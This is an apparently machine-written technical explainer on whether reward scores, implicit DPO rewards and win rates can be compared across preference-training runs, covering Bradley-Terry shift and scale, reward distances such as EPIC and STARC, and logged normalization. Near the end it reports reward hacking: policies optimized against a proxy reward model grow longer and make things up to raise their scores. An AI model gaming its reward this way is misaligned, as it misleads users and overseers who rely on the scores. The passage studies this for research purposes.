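# Comparing reward and preference scores across training runs with different scales

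## What do reward scores, implicit rewards and win rates measure?

In preference training, people, or models standing in for them, choose the better of two responses to the same prompt, and an optimizer shifts a language model toward the preferred kind of response. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) lists preference training as one of three kinds of post-training, the work developers do on a model after it has learned to predict text. The other two are instruction tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Preference training covers what no program can check, such as style, tact and when to refuse. Because there is no answer key, developers track its progress through scores.

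Suppose one training run finishes with a mean reward of 2.1 and another with a mean reward of 5.4. We can't tell from these numbers alone whether the second model is better. We also can't tell whether the difference of 3.3 or the ratio of about 2.5 is meaningful, or whether either model is fit to release. The other information we would need depends on where the numbers come from.

### From comparisons to a reward

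Each example in a preference dataset consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, split the process that generates this data into a distribution of prompts, two sources of responses, and the probability that a rater picks one response over the other. A developer chooses the prompts and the sources of responses, but not how raters behave. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating the labels as ground truth, since raters work under instructions and time pressure, reasonable raters disagree, and some reward confident but wrong answers. Most labels also record only which response won. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) uses labels in which raters also mark, on a graded scale, how much better the winner was.

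To get from comparisons to numbers, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model. Each response has a positive strength, and its chance of winning a comparison is its share of the two strengths added together. Writing each strength as the exponential of a score $r$ gives

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

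If two responses have equal scores, raters have a 50% chance of picking either one. A response that scores 1 point higher has a 73% chance of being picked, and one that scores 2 points higher has an 88% chance. If 2.1 and 5.4 were the scores of two responses to the same prompt, and the model fitted well, raters would pick the higher-scoring response about 96% of the time. That figure doesn't apply to the scores in the logs, because they are averages over many prompts and may come from two different scorers.

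The assumption requires consistent rankings and also fixes how the probabilities must combine, a rule that real raters' choices need not follow. In Zhang and Ranganath's example, if A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, then A has to beat C about 78% of the time.

A reward model is a network that learns the scores. Lambert describes the usual construction: take a language model, add a small linear layer on top of its last internal state, and read off a single number for the whole prompt and response. Training then minimizes

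$$\mathcal{L}(\phi)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\,\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $\phi$ stands for the network's parameters. The loss contains only the margin, the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's. Scores of 2.1 and 1.1 incur exactly the same loss as scores of −7 and −8. This is why Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, denies that a reward model is "an absolute measurement device".

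Some developers center reward scores on zero by convention. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that earlier projects shifted their rewards to average zero. The *TRL documentation* for Hugging Face's open-source training library describes an extra loss term, off by default, that pushes scores toward a mean of zero.

Reward models can score the same answers on very different scales. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score every possible one-token answer to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever, in one word. Over the tokens that the models shared, mean scores ranged from −30.4 to 16.6. Two versions of one developer's 27-billion-parameter model averaged −30.4 and −9.3. The spreads differed as much as the means. The 3.3 points between Run 1 and Run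 2 would be a little less than one standard deviation for the model with the widest spread, and about eighteen standard deviations for another model. Most of those tokens are word fragments and scraps of code, so the figures would change on realistic answers, but there is no reason to expect the scales to match.

### From a reward to a policy

The language model in training is the policy, written $\pi$: for each prompt it assigns a probability to every response. Training starts from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the instruction-tuned model, and the standard objective rewards high scores while charging for distance from that starting point:

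$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,r_\phi(x,y)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big],\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy has moved from the reference, in nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). The KL coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty per nat. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to the reference, and a small one lets it move further to increase reward. The penalty is there because a reward model is reliable only on text similar to what raters compared, and an unconstrained policy can end up producing text that scores well for bad reasons.

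The usual implementation of this formula subtracts the penalty from each response's reward and trains on the difference, so a run has two mean rewards, one before the penalty and one after. With $\beta=0.1$ and a divergence of 20 nats, Run 2's mean reward is 5.4 before the penalty and 3.4 after. If a log labels the value only "reward", the reader can't tell which mean it is.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. The penalized objective has an exact solution for any given reward, and Rafailov and colleagues rearranged that solution to express the reward in terms of the policy. Their loss is the reward-model loss above, with $\beta$ times a log-ratio of probabilities in place of $r_\phi$. It trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, as a classifier is trained on labelled examples, without reinforcement learning. The log still has columns called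 rewards, but they hold a different quantity from the rewards in Run 1 and Run 2.

### The three scores

The mean reward of a policy is the average score that a reward model gives to responses the policy itself produces:

$$R(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big].$$

The implicit reward belongs to a single response, and no outside scorer appears in it:

$$\hat r(x,y)=\beta\,\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

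With $\beta=0.1$, a response whose probability has doubled since training began has an implicit reward of 0.069. According to Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* page, a DPO log includes the average implicit reward of the preferred responses, the same average for the rejected ones, the average margin between them, and the share of pairs with a positive margin. The reference is by default the model before training, so every implicit reward starts at zero. A reward of zero means that the response is as probable as it was at the start, not that it is good or bad. The averages are taken over the dataset's responses rather than the policy's own, which Zhang and Ranganath criticize because a model may almost never produce the dataset's responses.

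The win rate sets the policy against a named opponent $\pi_0$, with a person or a model as judge:

$$W(\pi,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_0\sim\pi_0}\,\big[P(y\succ y_0\mid x)\big].$$

Zhang and Ranganath prove that only the win rate, and variants that apply an increasing function to each preference probability before averaging, meet two requirements for an evaluation. It must agree with the raters when there is only one prompt and one response on each side, and it must weight prompts, responses and opposing responses by how often they occur. If the function is the log-odds and the Bradley-Terry model holds, the average equals $R(\pi)-R(\pi_0)$, the policy's mean reward minus the opponent's. The mean reward is then a kind of win rate with the opponent's term left out. Zhang and Ranganath note that this result depends on the Bradley-Terry assumption.

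### Order, differences, ratios and zero

Psychologists studied what one can conclude from numbers on a scale long before reward models existed. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) classified scales by how one can change the numbers without losing the information they record. The hardness scale for minerals records only order, so any relabelling that keeps the order is equally valid. Celsius and Fahrenheit also record differences, and one converts between them by multiplying by one constant and adding another. Length records ratios too, so one can convert inches to centimetres but cannot move the zero point. *Measurement in Science*, an encyclopedia article, gives the standard warning that 60 °C is not twice as hot as 30 °C. It also adds a class for counts and probabilities, which Stevens later called absolute, where no conversion is possible. According to *Statistics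 and Theory of Measurement* (1996), the rule behind this classification is to use only statistics that stay the same across equally legitimate ways of assigning the numbers.

Claims about models differ in how much they ask of a scale.

| Claim | What the scale must fix |
|---|---|
| Run 2 is safer than Run 1 | Order |
| Run 2 gained more over Run 1 than Run 3 gained over Run 2 | Differences |
| Run 2 is twice as safe as Run 1 | Ratios, and so a true zero |
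| Run 2 is safe enough to release | A fixed zero, or another fixed point that means the same in every run |

Release decisions depend on the last of these claims. A reward model's zero is arbitrary and specific to that model. Celsius also has an arbitrary zero, but "below freezing" is meaningful because every Celsius thermometer uses the same zero, which marks the freezing point of water. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that a reward's absolute value has no built-in meaning as a probability, and that using it as a safety gate may require a further calibration step, which adjusts scores to match observed frequencies.

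Even saying that one run is "better on average" requires more than a ranking of the responses. If every response in Run 1 scores 2.1, while in Run 2 three-quarters of the responses score 0 and the rest score 21.6, the means are 2.1 and 5.4, as in the logs. Taking the square root of every score keeps all the responses in the same order but changes the means to 1.45 and 1.16, which puts Run 1 ahead. Run 1 has the higher median both before and after. If the Bradley-Terry model is right, taking square roots is invalid because it would change the predicted preference probabilities, and the mean is a sensible measure. If the scores are trustworthy only as a ranking, which run has the higher mean can depend on the choice of scale.

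Statisticians have never fully accepted Stevens's scheme. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object that its modern users ignore the early criticisms and decades of work in data analysis. Stevens himself conceded that averaging ordinal numbers often leads to fruitful results. Even without the typology, we can still test whether a conclusion would survive a change to the scores that the evidence cannot rule out. "Run 2 scores 3.3 higher" fails this test when the two runs had separate reward models, because adding 10 to every score from one model would have fitted its training comparisons just as well.

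Win rates are easier to compare across training runs, at least in principle, because they are probabilities and so have a fixed scale. A win rate of 50% always means parity with the opponent. But win rates also depend on the opponent, the judge and the prompts, so a model that wins 60% of the time against a weak opponent may be worse than one that wins 45% against a strong one.

### What can differ between two runs

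Someone comparing runs usually wants to know whether the policy behaves better at one checkpoint (the model saved at one point in training) than at another. Several other things can also change the score. The table shows which scores each one affects, assuming the implicit rewards come from a fixed set of responses. Temperature is a setting that makes sampling more random when high and more repetitive when low.

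| What differs | Mean reward | Implicit reward | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer | Directly | Not in the formula | Directly, as the judge |
| Prompts | Directly | Directly | Directly |
| $\beta$ | Through the policy | Directly and through the policy | Through the policy |
| Reference policy | Through the policy | Directly and through the policy | Through the policy, and directly if it is the opponent |
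| Temperature | Directly | Not at all | Directly, for both models |
| Checkpoint | Through the policy | Through the policy | Through the policy |

The cells marked "Directly" are the dangerous ones because the score can change while the policy stays the same. Run 2's score of 5.4 could come from easier prompts or from a reward model that gives higher scores. When a change affects the score through the policy, the model does behave differently, but a higher score may still be a poor guide to whether it behaves better.

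These effects are easier to separate in an example small enough to work by hand, with one prompt and three possible responses.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0 |
| b | 0.3 | 1 |
| c | 0.2 | 2 |

The starting model assigns the highest probability to the response with the lowest reward, a problem preference training is meant to correct. Before training, the mean reward is 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.7, and no policy can have a mean reward above 2. A fully trained policy's mean reward falls between 0.7 and 2 and depends on $\beta$, even though the rewards in the table never change.

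## Can scores from two separately trained reward models be compared?

The rewards 0, 1 and 2 in that table could just as well be 10, 11 and 12, since only margins matter to the Bradley-Terry model. The amount added can even change from prompt to prompt. Take any function $f(x)$ of the prompt alone and let $r'(x,y)=r(x,y)+f(x)$. Then

$$\sigma\big(r'(x,y_1)-r'(x,y_2)\big)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)+f(x)-r(x,y_2)-f(x)\big)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),$$

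so every predicted preference stays the same, and so does the likelihood of any set of comparisons. As Zhao notes, this makes a reward model's zero arbitrary for each prompt separately, which is a good deal worse than one arbitrary zero for the whole model.

### Shift

Suppose two reward models score a worse and a better answer to each of two questions.

| Question | Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
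| Recipe | Worse | 1 | 11 |
| Recipe | Better | 3 | 13 |
| Medical | Worse | 0 | −4 |
| Medical | Better | 2 | −2 |

Both models score the better answer 2 points higher on each question, so both predict that raters will pick it 88% of the time. Model 2's scores are 10 points higher than model 1's on the recipe question and 4 points lower on the medical one.

Suppose a careless policy always gives the worse answer and a careful policy always gives the better one. Model 1 gives them mean rewards of 0.5 and 2.5, and model 2 gives them 3.5 and 5.5. Each model scores the careful policy 2 points higher. But if model 2 scores the careless policy and model 1 scores the careful one, the careless policy scores higher, 3.5 to 2.5. The ranking can also be wrong with a single model if the prompts differ, since model 2 gives the careless policy 11 on the recipe question and the careful policy −2 on the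 medical one.

In general, if policy $\pi_1$ answers prompts from a distribution $D_1$ and $\pi_2$ answers prompts from $D_2$, the shift changes the gap between their mean rewards by

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_1}f(x)-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_2}f(x).$$

This is zero when the prompts are the same. With two reward models there are two different functions $f$, and nothing makes them cancel.

The shift adds the same amount to the penalized objective for every policy, so it doesn't change which policy is best, as Rafailov and colleagues prove. Two runs that each reached the optimum, one against model 1 and one against model 2, would therefore end with the same policy. If the two questions were equally common, their logged mean rewards would still differ by 3 points, which is nearly the whole gap between Run 1 and Run 2.

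The ambiguity comes from how developers collect comparisons. In a typical preference dataset, each response is compared only once, with one other response to the same prompt, so no chain of comparisons links the recipe question to the medical one. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts this with a chatbot arena, where 130 language models were compared 1.7 million times and each had a long record against the others. Sun and colleagues see no inherent advantage in comparing only responses to the same prompt, and argue for letting raters compare responses to different prompts.

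Comparing responses to different prompts would remove most of the freedom to shift scores. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) analyse comparisons between sequences of actions that may begin in different starting states, which correspond to prompts here. With enough of these comparisons, the only shift left is one constant shared by all starting states. A single reward model's scores would then be comparable across prompts, but two models' scores could still differ by a constant.

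An option that takes less work is to fix the zero point during training. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) wanted to combine the scores of several reward models. They point out that taking the median or minimum score is meaningless if each model's scores are shifted by a different amount on each prompt. They added a small penalty on the square of the sum of the two scores in each training pair, which pulls the pair's midpoint toward zero. A score of zero then means roughly "halfway between the two training responses". Both responses may have been excellent or both terrible, so this zero is no better as a threshold for release.

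### Scale

Multiplying the scores is a different matter from adding to them, because it changes the predicted preferences. Doubling model 1's scores would widen its margins from 2 to 4 and raise its prediction from 88% to 98%. If 88 out of 100 raters really do pick the better answer, the doubled model fits worse. When a share $p$ of raters agree on a pair, the loss is lowest at a margin of

$$m=\log\frac{p}{1-p},$$

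which is 1 for 73% agreement, 2 for 88% and about 2.9 for 95%. So noisy labels fix the scale, provided that the logistic function is the right link between scores and choices. A rival model from psychology, due to Thurstone, uses the normal distribution instead, and under that model 88% agreement corresponds to a margin of about 1.2.

Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons determine the scale of the reward if they contain logistic noise, but not if they are noise-free. A rater who never makes mistakes shows only which response is better, not by how much. Noisy raters split more evenly when two responses are closer in reward, so their votes also indicate the size of the difference. Skalse and colleagues add that the result relies heavily on the exact form of the noise and on having infinite data.

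Real training data are often nearer to the noiseless case. If every label on a pair agrees, then $p=1$ and no finite margin is best. The loss on that pair is 0.127 at a margin of 2, 0.018 at 4 and 0.0003 at 8, so stretching the scores always lowers the loss further. Most pairs carry a single label, so the same is true for a network large enough to memorize its training pairs, even if raters would have disagreed. The scale then depends on how long training lasts and how strongly regularization, such as a penalty on large parameters, limits the scores. Two developers who use the same data but stop training at different points can end up with different scales. The penalty that Eisenstein and colleagues used doesn't prevent this, because it acts on the sum of the two scores and doesn't constrain their difference.

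The scale of a reward model's scores also depends on who labeled its data. Sun and colleagues give one derivation of the Bradley-Terry model in which each rater sees the true score plus a personal bias, and the difference between the biases on two responses follows a logistic distribution with spread $b$. The chance that a rater picks $y_1$ is then $\sigma((r_1-r_2)/b)$. The data can't separate $b$ from the scores, so the fitted scores are the true scores divided by $b$. In effect, the unit of a reward score is the amount by which that model's raters disagree. Suppose careful raters prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ 95% of the time and hurried raters prefer it 73% of the time. A reward model for the careful group should give a margin of 2.9 and one for the hurried group a margin of 1, and both would be correct about their own raters. A language model judge that always returns the same verdict on the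 same pair produces deterministic labels, which again leave the scale undetermined.

All this assumes that some set of Bradley-Terry scores fits the preferences. When none does, *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that the best-fitting reward depends on the distribution the responses came from. Under Bradley-Terry, the results for A against B and B against C in Zhang and Ranganath's example imply that A beats C 78% of the time, a margin of 1.25. Suppose raters actually pick A over C only 65% of the time, a margin of 0.62. A dataset containing only A–B and B–C pairs will still produce a margin of 1.25, while one made up mostly of A–C pairs will pull the margin down toward 0.62. The raters are the same in both cases, and *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* shows that more data of the same kind won't remove the difference.

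### Same data, different seed

If two reward models agreed once their scores were corrected for shift and scale, the scores would be easy to compare. The best test of this is a pair of models that differ only in their random seed. Eisenstein and colleagues trained five copies of the T5 language model from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. Copies of the same size differed only in the seed, which set their starting parameters and the sample of text they trained on. The researchers then turned each copy into a reward model five times, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

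The 25 models looked interchangeable on held-out comparisons. At the largest size, their accuracy averaged 71.4% on summaries of Reddit posts (standard deviation 0.8 points) and 69.2% on helpfulness in dialogue (standard deviation 0.6 points). Each model then picked the best of 16 responses to the same prompt.

| Share of prompts with the same top pick out of 16 (largest models) | Summaries | Dialogue |
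|---|---|---|
| Same pretraining seed, different fine-tuning seed | 57% | 55% |
| Different pretraining seed | 40% | 44% |
| Chance | 6% | 6% |

A reward model's top pick depends only on the order of its scores within one prompt. Shifting or rescaling the scores doesn't change that order, so converting one model's scores to the other's scale would not remove these disagreements. Using larger models didn't remove them either. For summaries, models with different pretraining seeds agreed on the top pick for 45% of prompts at the smallest size and 40% at the largest.

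The disagreement also inflates measured gains. When the largest models selected the best of 64 summaries, the selecting model gave its choices a mean score of 2.88, against 0.67 for a single summary drawn at random. Models with a different pretraining seed gave the same choices 2.35, so about a quarter of the apparent improvement was specific to the model that made the selection. These figures are averages over the whole set of models, so differences in scale between individual models should largely cancel out. When a policy was trained with reinforcement learning against one reward model, the models' rankings of its responses diverged further as training went on, especially when the KL coefficient was small.

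These were small models by today's standards, and the exact percentages shouldn't carry over to current reward models, but the reasoning still applies. Two models with a held-out accuracy of about 70% can make many different mistakes, and picking the top-scoring response out of many favors responses that a model has mistakenly scored too high.

### Distances that ignore shift and scale

If the raw scores of two reward models can't be compared, we can still ask how similar the models are. Reinforcement learning researchers developed distance measures for this, mostly with games and robots in mind. In their setting, an agent in state $s$ takes action $a$, arrives in state $s'$ and receives a reward $R(s,a,s')$. A discount factor $\gamma$ gives each later reward less weight.

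Reward functions in this setting can differ by more than a constant and still favour the same behaviour. One such change, called potential shaping, assigns any number $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, to each state and adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for every step. Over a long enough path, the potentials of later states cancel and only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, where $s_0$ is the starting state. The agent's actions can't change where it started, so the best policy stays the same.

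Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC, which works in three steps:

1. Remove the shaping. EPIC replaces each reward with

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where $S$ and $S'$ are states and $A$ is an action, all drawn independently from fixed distributions. If shaping lowers the reward for leaving $s$, it lowers the average $\mathbb{E}[R(s,A,S')]$ by the same amount, and the subtraction cancels it.

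2. Draw a sample of transitions and compute the Pearson correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted reward functions. Adding a constant to either one, or multiplying it by a positive number, leaves $\rho$ unchanged.

3. Convert the correlation to a distance, $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. This is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

A chatbot that answers a single prompt is a much simpler case. The state is the prompt $x$, the action is the response $y$, and nothing follows, so we can set $\gamma=0$. Shaping then adds $-\Phi(x)$, which is just an arbitrary function of the prompt, and the formula in step 1 shrinks to

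$$C(r)(x,y)=r(x,y)-\mathbb{E}_{A}\big[r(x,A)\big].$$

Subtracting each prompt's average score makes both models in the recipe and medical example give −1 to every worse answer and +1 to every better one. The correlation is 1 and the distance is 0, as it should be for two models that predict identical preferences.

Skipping this step can be seriously misleading. The raw scores of models 1 and 2 have a correlation of only 0.56, for a distance of 0.47, which understates their agreement. Overstating agreement is more worrying. A third model that swaps model 2's scores within each question would give 13 and 11 on the recipe question and −2 and −4 on the medical one. It ranks both pairs of answers in the opposite order from model 2, yet their raw scores have a correlation of 0.97 because both models score recipe answers far above medical ones. After subtracting the averages, the correlation is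 −1. Anyone who reports a correlation between two reward models over a mixed set of prompts should say whether they subtracted the prompt averages first.

Gleave and colleagues prove that regret is at most a multiple of the EPIC distance between two reward functions. Regret here is the reward a policy loses under one function because it was optimized for the other. The multiple depends on the size of the rewards, the discount factor and how well the sampled transitions cover what the policies would do.

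The first step draws $S'$ independently of $s$ and $A$, so in practice it evaluates the reward on transitions that can't happen. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, give the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. A learned reward function has had no data on anything like that, so its value there is close to arbitrary. Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) instead draws next states from a model of the environment, which keeps the transitions near the training data. In two simulated tasks, multi-agent navigation and a robot arm task, DARD predicted policy performance from learned rewards better than EPIC did. But it is somewhat less robust, because EPIC's use of impossible transitions allows it to cover environments with different rules.

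Single prompts have no next states, so this problem doesn't arise, but a similar one does because the average score for a prompt depends on which responses are included. Random strings of tokens are as unrealistic for a chatbot as teleporting is for a robot, so a sensible comparison would use responses that the policies in question might really produce.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, object to both distances. STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances that remove shaping, along with any change that moves reward between possible next states without altering an action's average reward. They then divide by a measure of size and take the distance between the results. Write $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for a policy's expected total reward under the two reward functions. For some constant $U$, every STARC distance $d$ satisfies

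$$J_1(\pi_1)-J_1(\pi_2)\le U\,\big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi)-\min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big)\,d(R_1,R_2)\quad\text{whenever } J_2(\pi_2)\ge J_2(\pi_1).$$

If a developer moves from $\pi_1$ to $\pi_2$ because the second reward function favours the move, the loss under the first is at most a constant multiple of the STARC distance between the two functions. This loss is measured as a fraction of the range between the best and worst expected returns achievable under the first function. In the worst case, the loss is also at least a constant multiple of the distance. A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for a low worst-case loss, and any other distance that gives both bounds agrees with STARC up to constant factors. The distance is zero exactly when the two reward functions rank all policies the same way.

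EPIC's bound on regret uses the overall size of the rewards, while STARC's uses the range between the best and worst policies. Skalse and colleagues show that the size can be enormous when the range is tiny, in which case a small EPIC distance guarantees very little about regret. The two-question example is a mild case. The root-mean-square score is 1.9 for model 1 and 8.8 for model 2, and the difference comes entirely from the shifts. Both models would have the same EPIC distance from any third reward model, but the bound on regret would be almost five times looser under model 2, even though no policy can gain or lose more than 2 points under either. Skalse and colleagues also find that EPIC can report a positive distance between rewards that rank policies identically in every environment. DARD has no proven bound on regret, and impossible transitions can still affect it.

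In a test on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, EPIC's correlation with regret was 0.778, DARD's was 0.782 and a comparable STARC distance's was 0.856, a moderate improvement. In a simulated robot arm environment, the distance between a reward function and a shaped copy of itself was estimated from samples at about 0.9, although the true value was 0. The estimated distance between the reward function and its exact opposite was 1.7. The estimates put the two in the right order, but they are too inaccurate to use as absolute distances.

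Limited data and computation also make comparison harder. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, argue that EPIC and DARD become unreliable when the sample covers few of the possible transitions. They also note that STARC needs estimates of long-run value, which can take nearly as much computation as the policy training it was meant to avoid. Their own distance uses additional averages to handle sparse samples. Most of these calculations are unnecessary for single-prompt chatbots, because the shaping steps in EPIC, DARD and the value-based version of STARC all reduce to subtracting each prompt's average score.

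Subtracting one average per prompt isn't enough for reward models that score the steps of a worked solution, because two half-finished solutions to the same problem are different states, and each can have its own shift. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* that a state-only term which is harmless with a single turn no longer cancels at the level of steps or tokens, because it carries over into later states.

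### What a small distance leaves open

A distance measures how much two reward models differ but doesn't show which one is right. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, therefore recommends these distances mainly for datasets that include the true rewards. Outside benchmarks, where true rewards are rare, Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping reward models by distance and trusting the larger groups, because several methods arrived at similar answers. But models trained on the same comparisons can also agree because they picked up the same quirk. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models with different pretraining seeds shared some mistakes. In the dialogue data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses were lists. After reinforcement learning with three of the five reward models, or with the average of all five models' scores, roughly half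 the outputs were lists.

Ignoring scale is also a choice with consequences. Double all of model 1's scores and its EPIC distance from the original is still zero. Without a penalty that is the right answer, since both versions have the same best policy. With a KL penalty it is wrong, because

$$2r-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}=2\Big(r-\tfrac{\beta}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big),$$

and training on the doubled scores has the same effect as halving the KL coefficient. The policy moves further from the reference. Skalse and colleagues had proved a similar result in their 2022 paper for policies with an entropy bonus, a close relative of the KL penalty: shaping leaves such policies unchanged, but rescaling the reward does not. Two reward models at distance zero can therefore produce two different chatbots from the same settings.

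## Does a rising score from one fixed reward model show that a checkpoint is better?

When one frozen reward model scores two checkpoints on the same prompts, the shift $f(x)$ cancels and both scores use the same unit. A rise in mean reward from 2.1 to 5.4 then means that this reward model scores the later checkpoint's responses 3.3 points higher on average. The later checkpoint is better only if higher scores still correspond to better responses after the policy's outputs have moved away from the kind of text the reward model was trained on. In experiments with a separate measure of quality, they usually do at first but often stop doing so later.

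### Normalized rewards in the log

This cancellation applies to raw scores, but some logs record rescaled scores instead. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm for RLHF, trains more steadily when rewards have a mean near zero and a constant spread. Developers therefore often rescale the rewards before each update, and some ways of rescaling make the logged curve useless for comparing checkpoints.

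Normalizing scores with fixed constants does no harm, because it changes the unit once and the curve keeps its shape. According to *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025), most open-source PPO code does this by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation, both taken from a calibration dataset.

Standardizing scores with statistics that change during training can hide improvement. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) gives the formula for standardizing each batch by its own mean and standard deviation. With this formula, scores of 1, 2 and 3 become −1, 0 and 1, and so do scores of 5, 6 and 7 later in the run. The logged mean therefore stays at zero however much the policy improves.

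The recipe in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) uses the history of the run instead. With $\bar r$ and $s$ as the mean and standard deviation of the rewards so far, each reward becomes

$$\tilde r=\operatorname{clip}\Big(\frac{r-\bar r}{s},\,-\delta,\,\delta\Big),$$

where $\delta$ limits how large the result can be. Suppose the raw mean reward climbs steadily from 0 to 10 over 1,000 steps and then stays at 10 for another 1,000. The rewards within each batch have a standard deviation of 1, and there is no clipping.

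| Step | Raw mean reward | Running mean | Running standard deviation | Logged mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.04 | 0.48 |
| 500 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.76 | 1.42 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 5.0 | 3.06 | 1.64 |
| 2,000 | 10 | 7.5 | 3.38 | 0.74 |

Between steps 500 and 2,000, the raw reward doubles but the logged reward falls by about half. The logged curve also nearly flattens between steps 500 and 1,000, while the raw reward keeps climbing at the same rate as before. Clipping distorts the curve further. One of the limits tested in *Secrets of RLHF*, 0.3, would cap every logged mean in the table at that value. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) keeps a separate running mean and standard deviation for each prompt given to an image generator, so the same scaling distortion occurs within each prompt.

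Logging the raw score as well solves this problem. The PPO trainer in Hugging Face's library records the reward model's mean score and the reward after the KL penalty in separate columns. If a log contains only normalized values, a developer can still recover the raw curve by rescoring saved responses with the frozen reward model.

### Gold reward rises and then falls

The proxy reward is the score that training optimizes, and the gold reward is the separate standard of quality. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports that a higher proxy reward usually goes with better responses early in training, but that superficial features can come to dominate the score under stronger optimization. Even a length limit can make the score unreliable. Lambert notes that reward models give unpredictable scores to answers that such a limit regularly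 cuts short.

*Secrets of RLHF* trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with ordinary PPO. The training loss converged and the reward rose, but neither human raters nor GPT-4 found that higher rewards meant better behaviour. The policy's answers became longer and more predictable. The paper also examined the held-out pairs on which its reward models disagreed most with raters. In these pairs, the Chinese reward model had given higher scores to longer answers, some of which contained invented facts. The English one had given low scores to answers that admitted a lack of information, so a policy can raise its score on such reward models by making things up.

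Measuring the whole curve takes far more human ratings than most projects can afford. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a reward model in place of people. This gold model, with 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on nine tenths of the pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized policies from the GPT-3 series against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

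Gao and colleagues also corrected for shift and scale. They recentred every reward model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and divided the gold scores by their standard deviation. They also rescaled each proxy's scores to match the gold model's preference probabilities, because noiseless labels don't determine a proxy's scale.

They tested PPO and a simpler method called best-of-$n$, which samples $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-$n$ leaves the policy's parameters unchanged but still shifts the distribution of responses. They computed its KL divergence as $\log n-(n-1)/n$, which is 1.4 nats for $n=10$ and 5.9 for $n=1{,}000$. With $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ as the distance from the starting policy, the gold reward followed the curves

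$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants that differ between the methods. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite.

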